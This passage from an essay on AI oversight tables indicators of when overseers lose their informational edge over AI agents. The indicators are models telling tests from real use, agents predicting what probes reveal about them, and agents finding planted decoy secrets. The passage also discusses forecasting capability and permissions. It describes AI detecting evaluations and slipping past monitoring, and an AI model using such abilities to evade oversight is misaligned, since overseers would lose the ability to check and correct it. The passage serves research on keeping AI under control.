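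| Private knowledge | Indicator | Latest value | Main driver of loss | What could stop the loss | Sign of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | AUROC for telling new, realistic tests from real use | About 0.50 for replayed chats (GPT-5.2) | Capability | Tests built from recent real use | Near-perfect separation, and correct guesses about what each test rewards |
| Internals and records across users | Share of agents that can read their own activations or other users' conversations | None published | Permission | Access controls | Agents in ordinary use can predict what probes will show about them |
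| Local and tacit knowledge | How often experts are right when the model rates two cases the same but they differ | 42 of 44 pairs, against a score using nine facts | Permission, and capability for tacit skill | Privacy law, legal privilege, unrecorded conversation | About half right, in a study large enough to detect an advantage |
| Wants and intentions | Accuracy in predicting a person's choices, compared with the person's own consistency | 72.8% against 79.5%, on surveys | Both | New situations and changes of mind | Equal accuracy on unfamiliar decisions with real stakes |
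| Deliberate secrets | Share of planted decoy secrets that agents find | None published | Both | Offline storage, last-minute random choices | Agents regularly find decoys in the best-protected store |

Some of the latest values are weak evidence. The doctors' result of 42 of 44 pairs doesn't show much about how they would do against a language model that reads the whole file. The 0.50 for replayed chats may not last. Even after Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of conversations, the model that originally wrote a conversation still affected whether judges thought it was a test. A future model might learn to spot a replay from an older model's style in the earlier messages.

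AI capability and permission to use records need different forecasts. A more capable model can reduce every overseer's advantage on the day of its release, unless they stay with the old model. Permission spreads from one organisation to the next, and an overseer can withdraw it, but this does not undo any training already done on the records. Benchmark trends are some guide to capability, though forecasters have more often underestimated its pace than overestimated it. An annual survey of companies' settings and contracts would be more useful for forecasting permission.

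An organisation can separate the two by testing old and new models with old and new permissions. Suppose the hotel manager wants to know how well an agent can predict her decisions about suppliers, and gets these results:

| | Without meeting transcripts | With meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 75% |
| New model | 65% | 90% |

The new model alone adds 5 points and the transcripts alone add 15, but together they add 30, because the better model learns more from the same transcripts. If the manager gave the old model access to the transcripts because 75% seemed harmless, the upgrade takes the agent to 90% without anyone changing a permission. She should review old permissions whenever the model changes.

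The sign of loss should be defined precisely and checked by somebody else. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and an outside evaluator with access to private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, overseers could easily disagree about whether they have lost their informational advantage.

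With clear definitions, AI systems could also do some of the forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best people on traditional questions. An organisation could therefore cheaply get a new forecast for every indicator each month. But the most useful questions here are conditional, such as how much less doctors would add to a model's predictions if their hospital began recording consultations. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.
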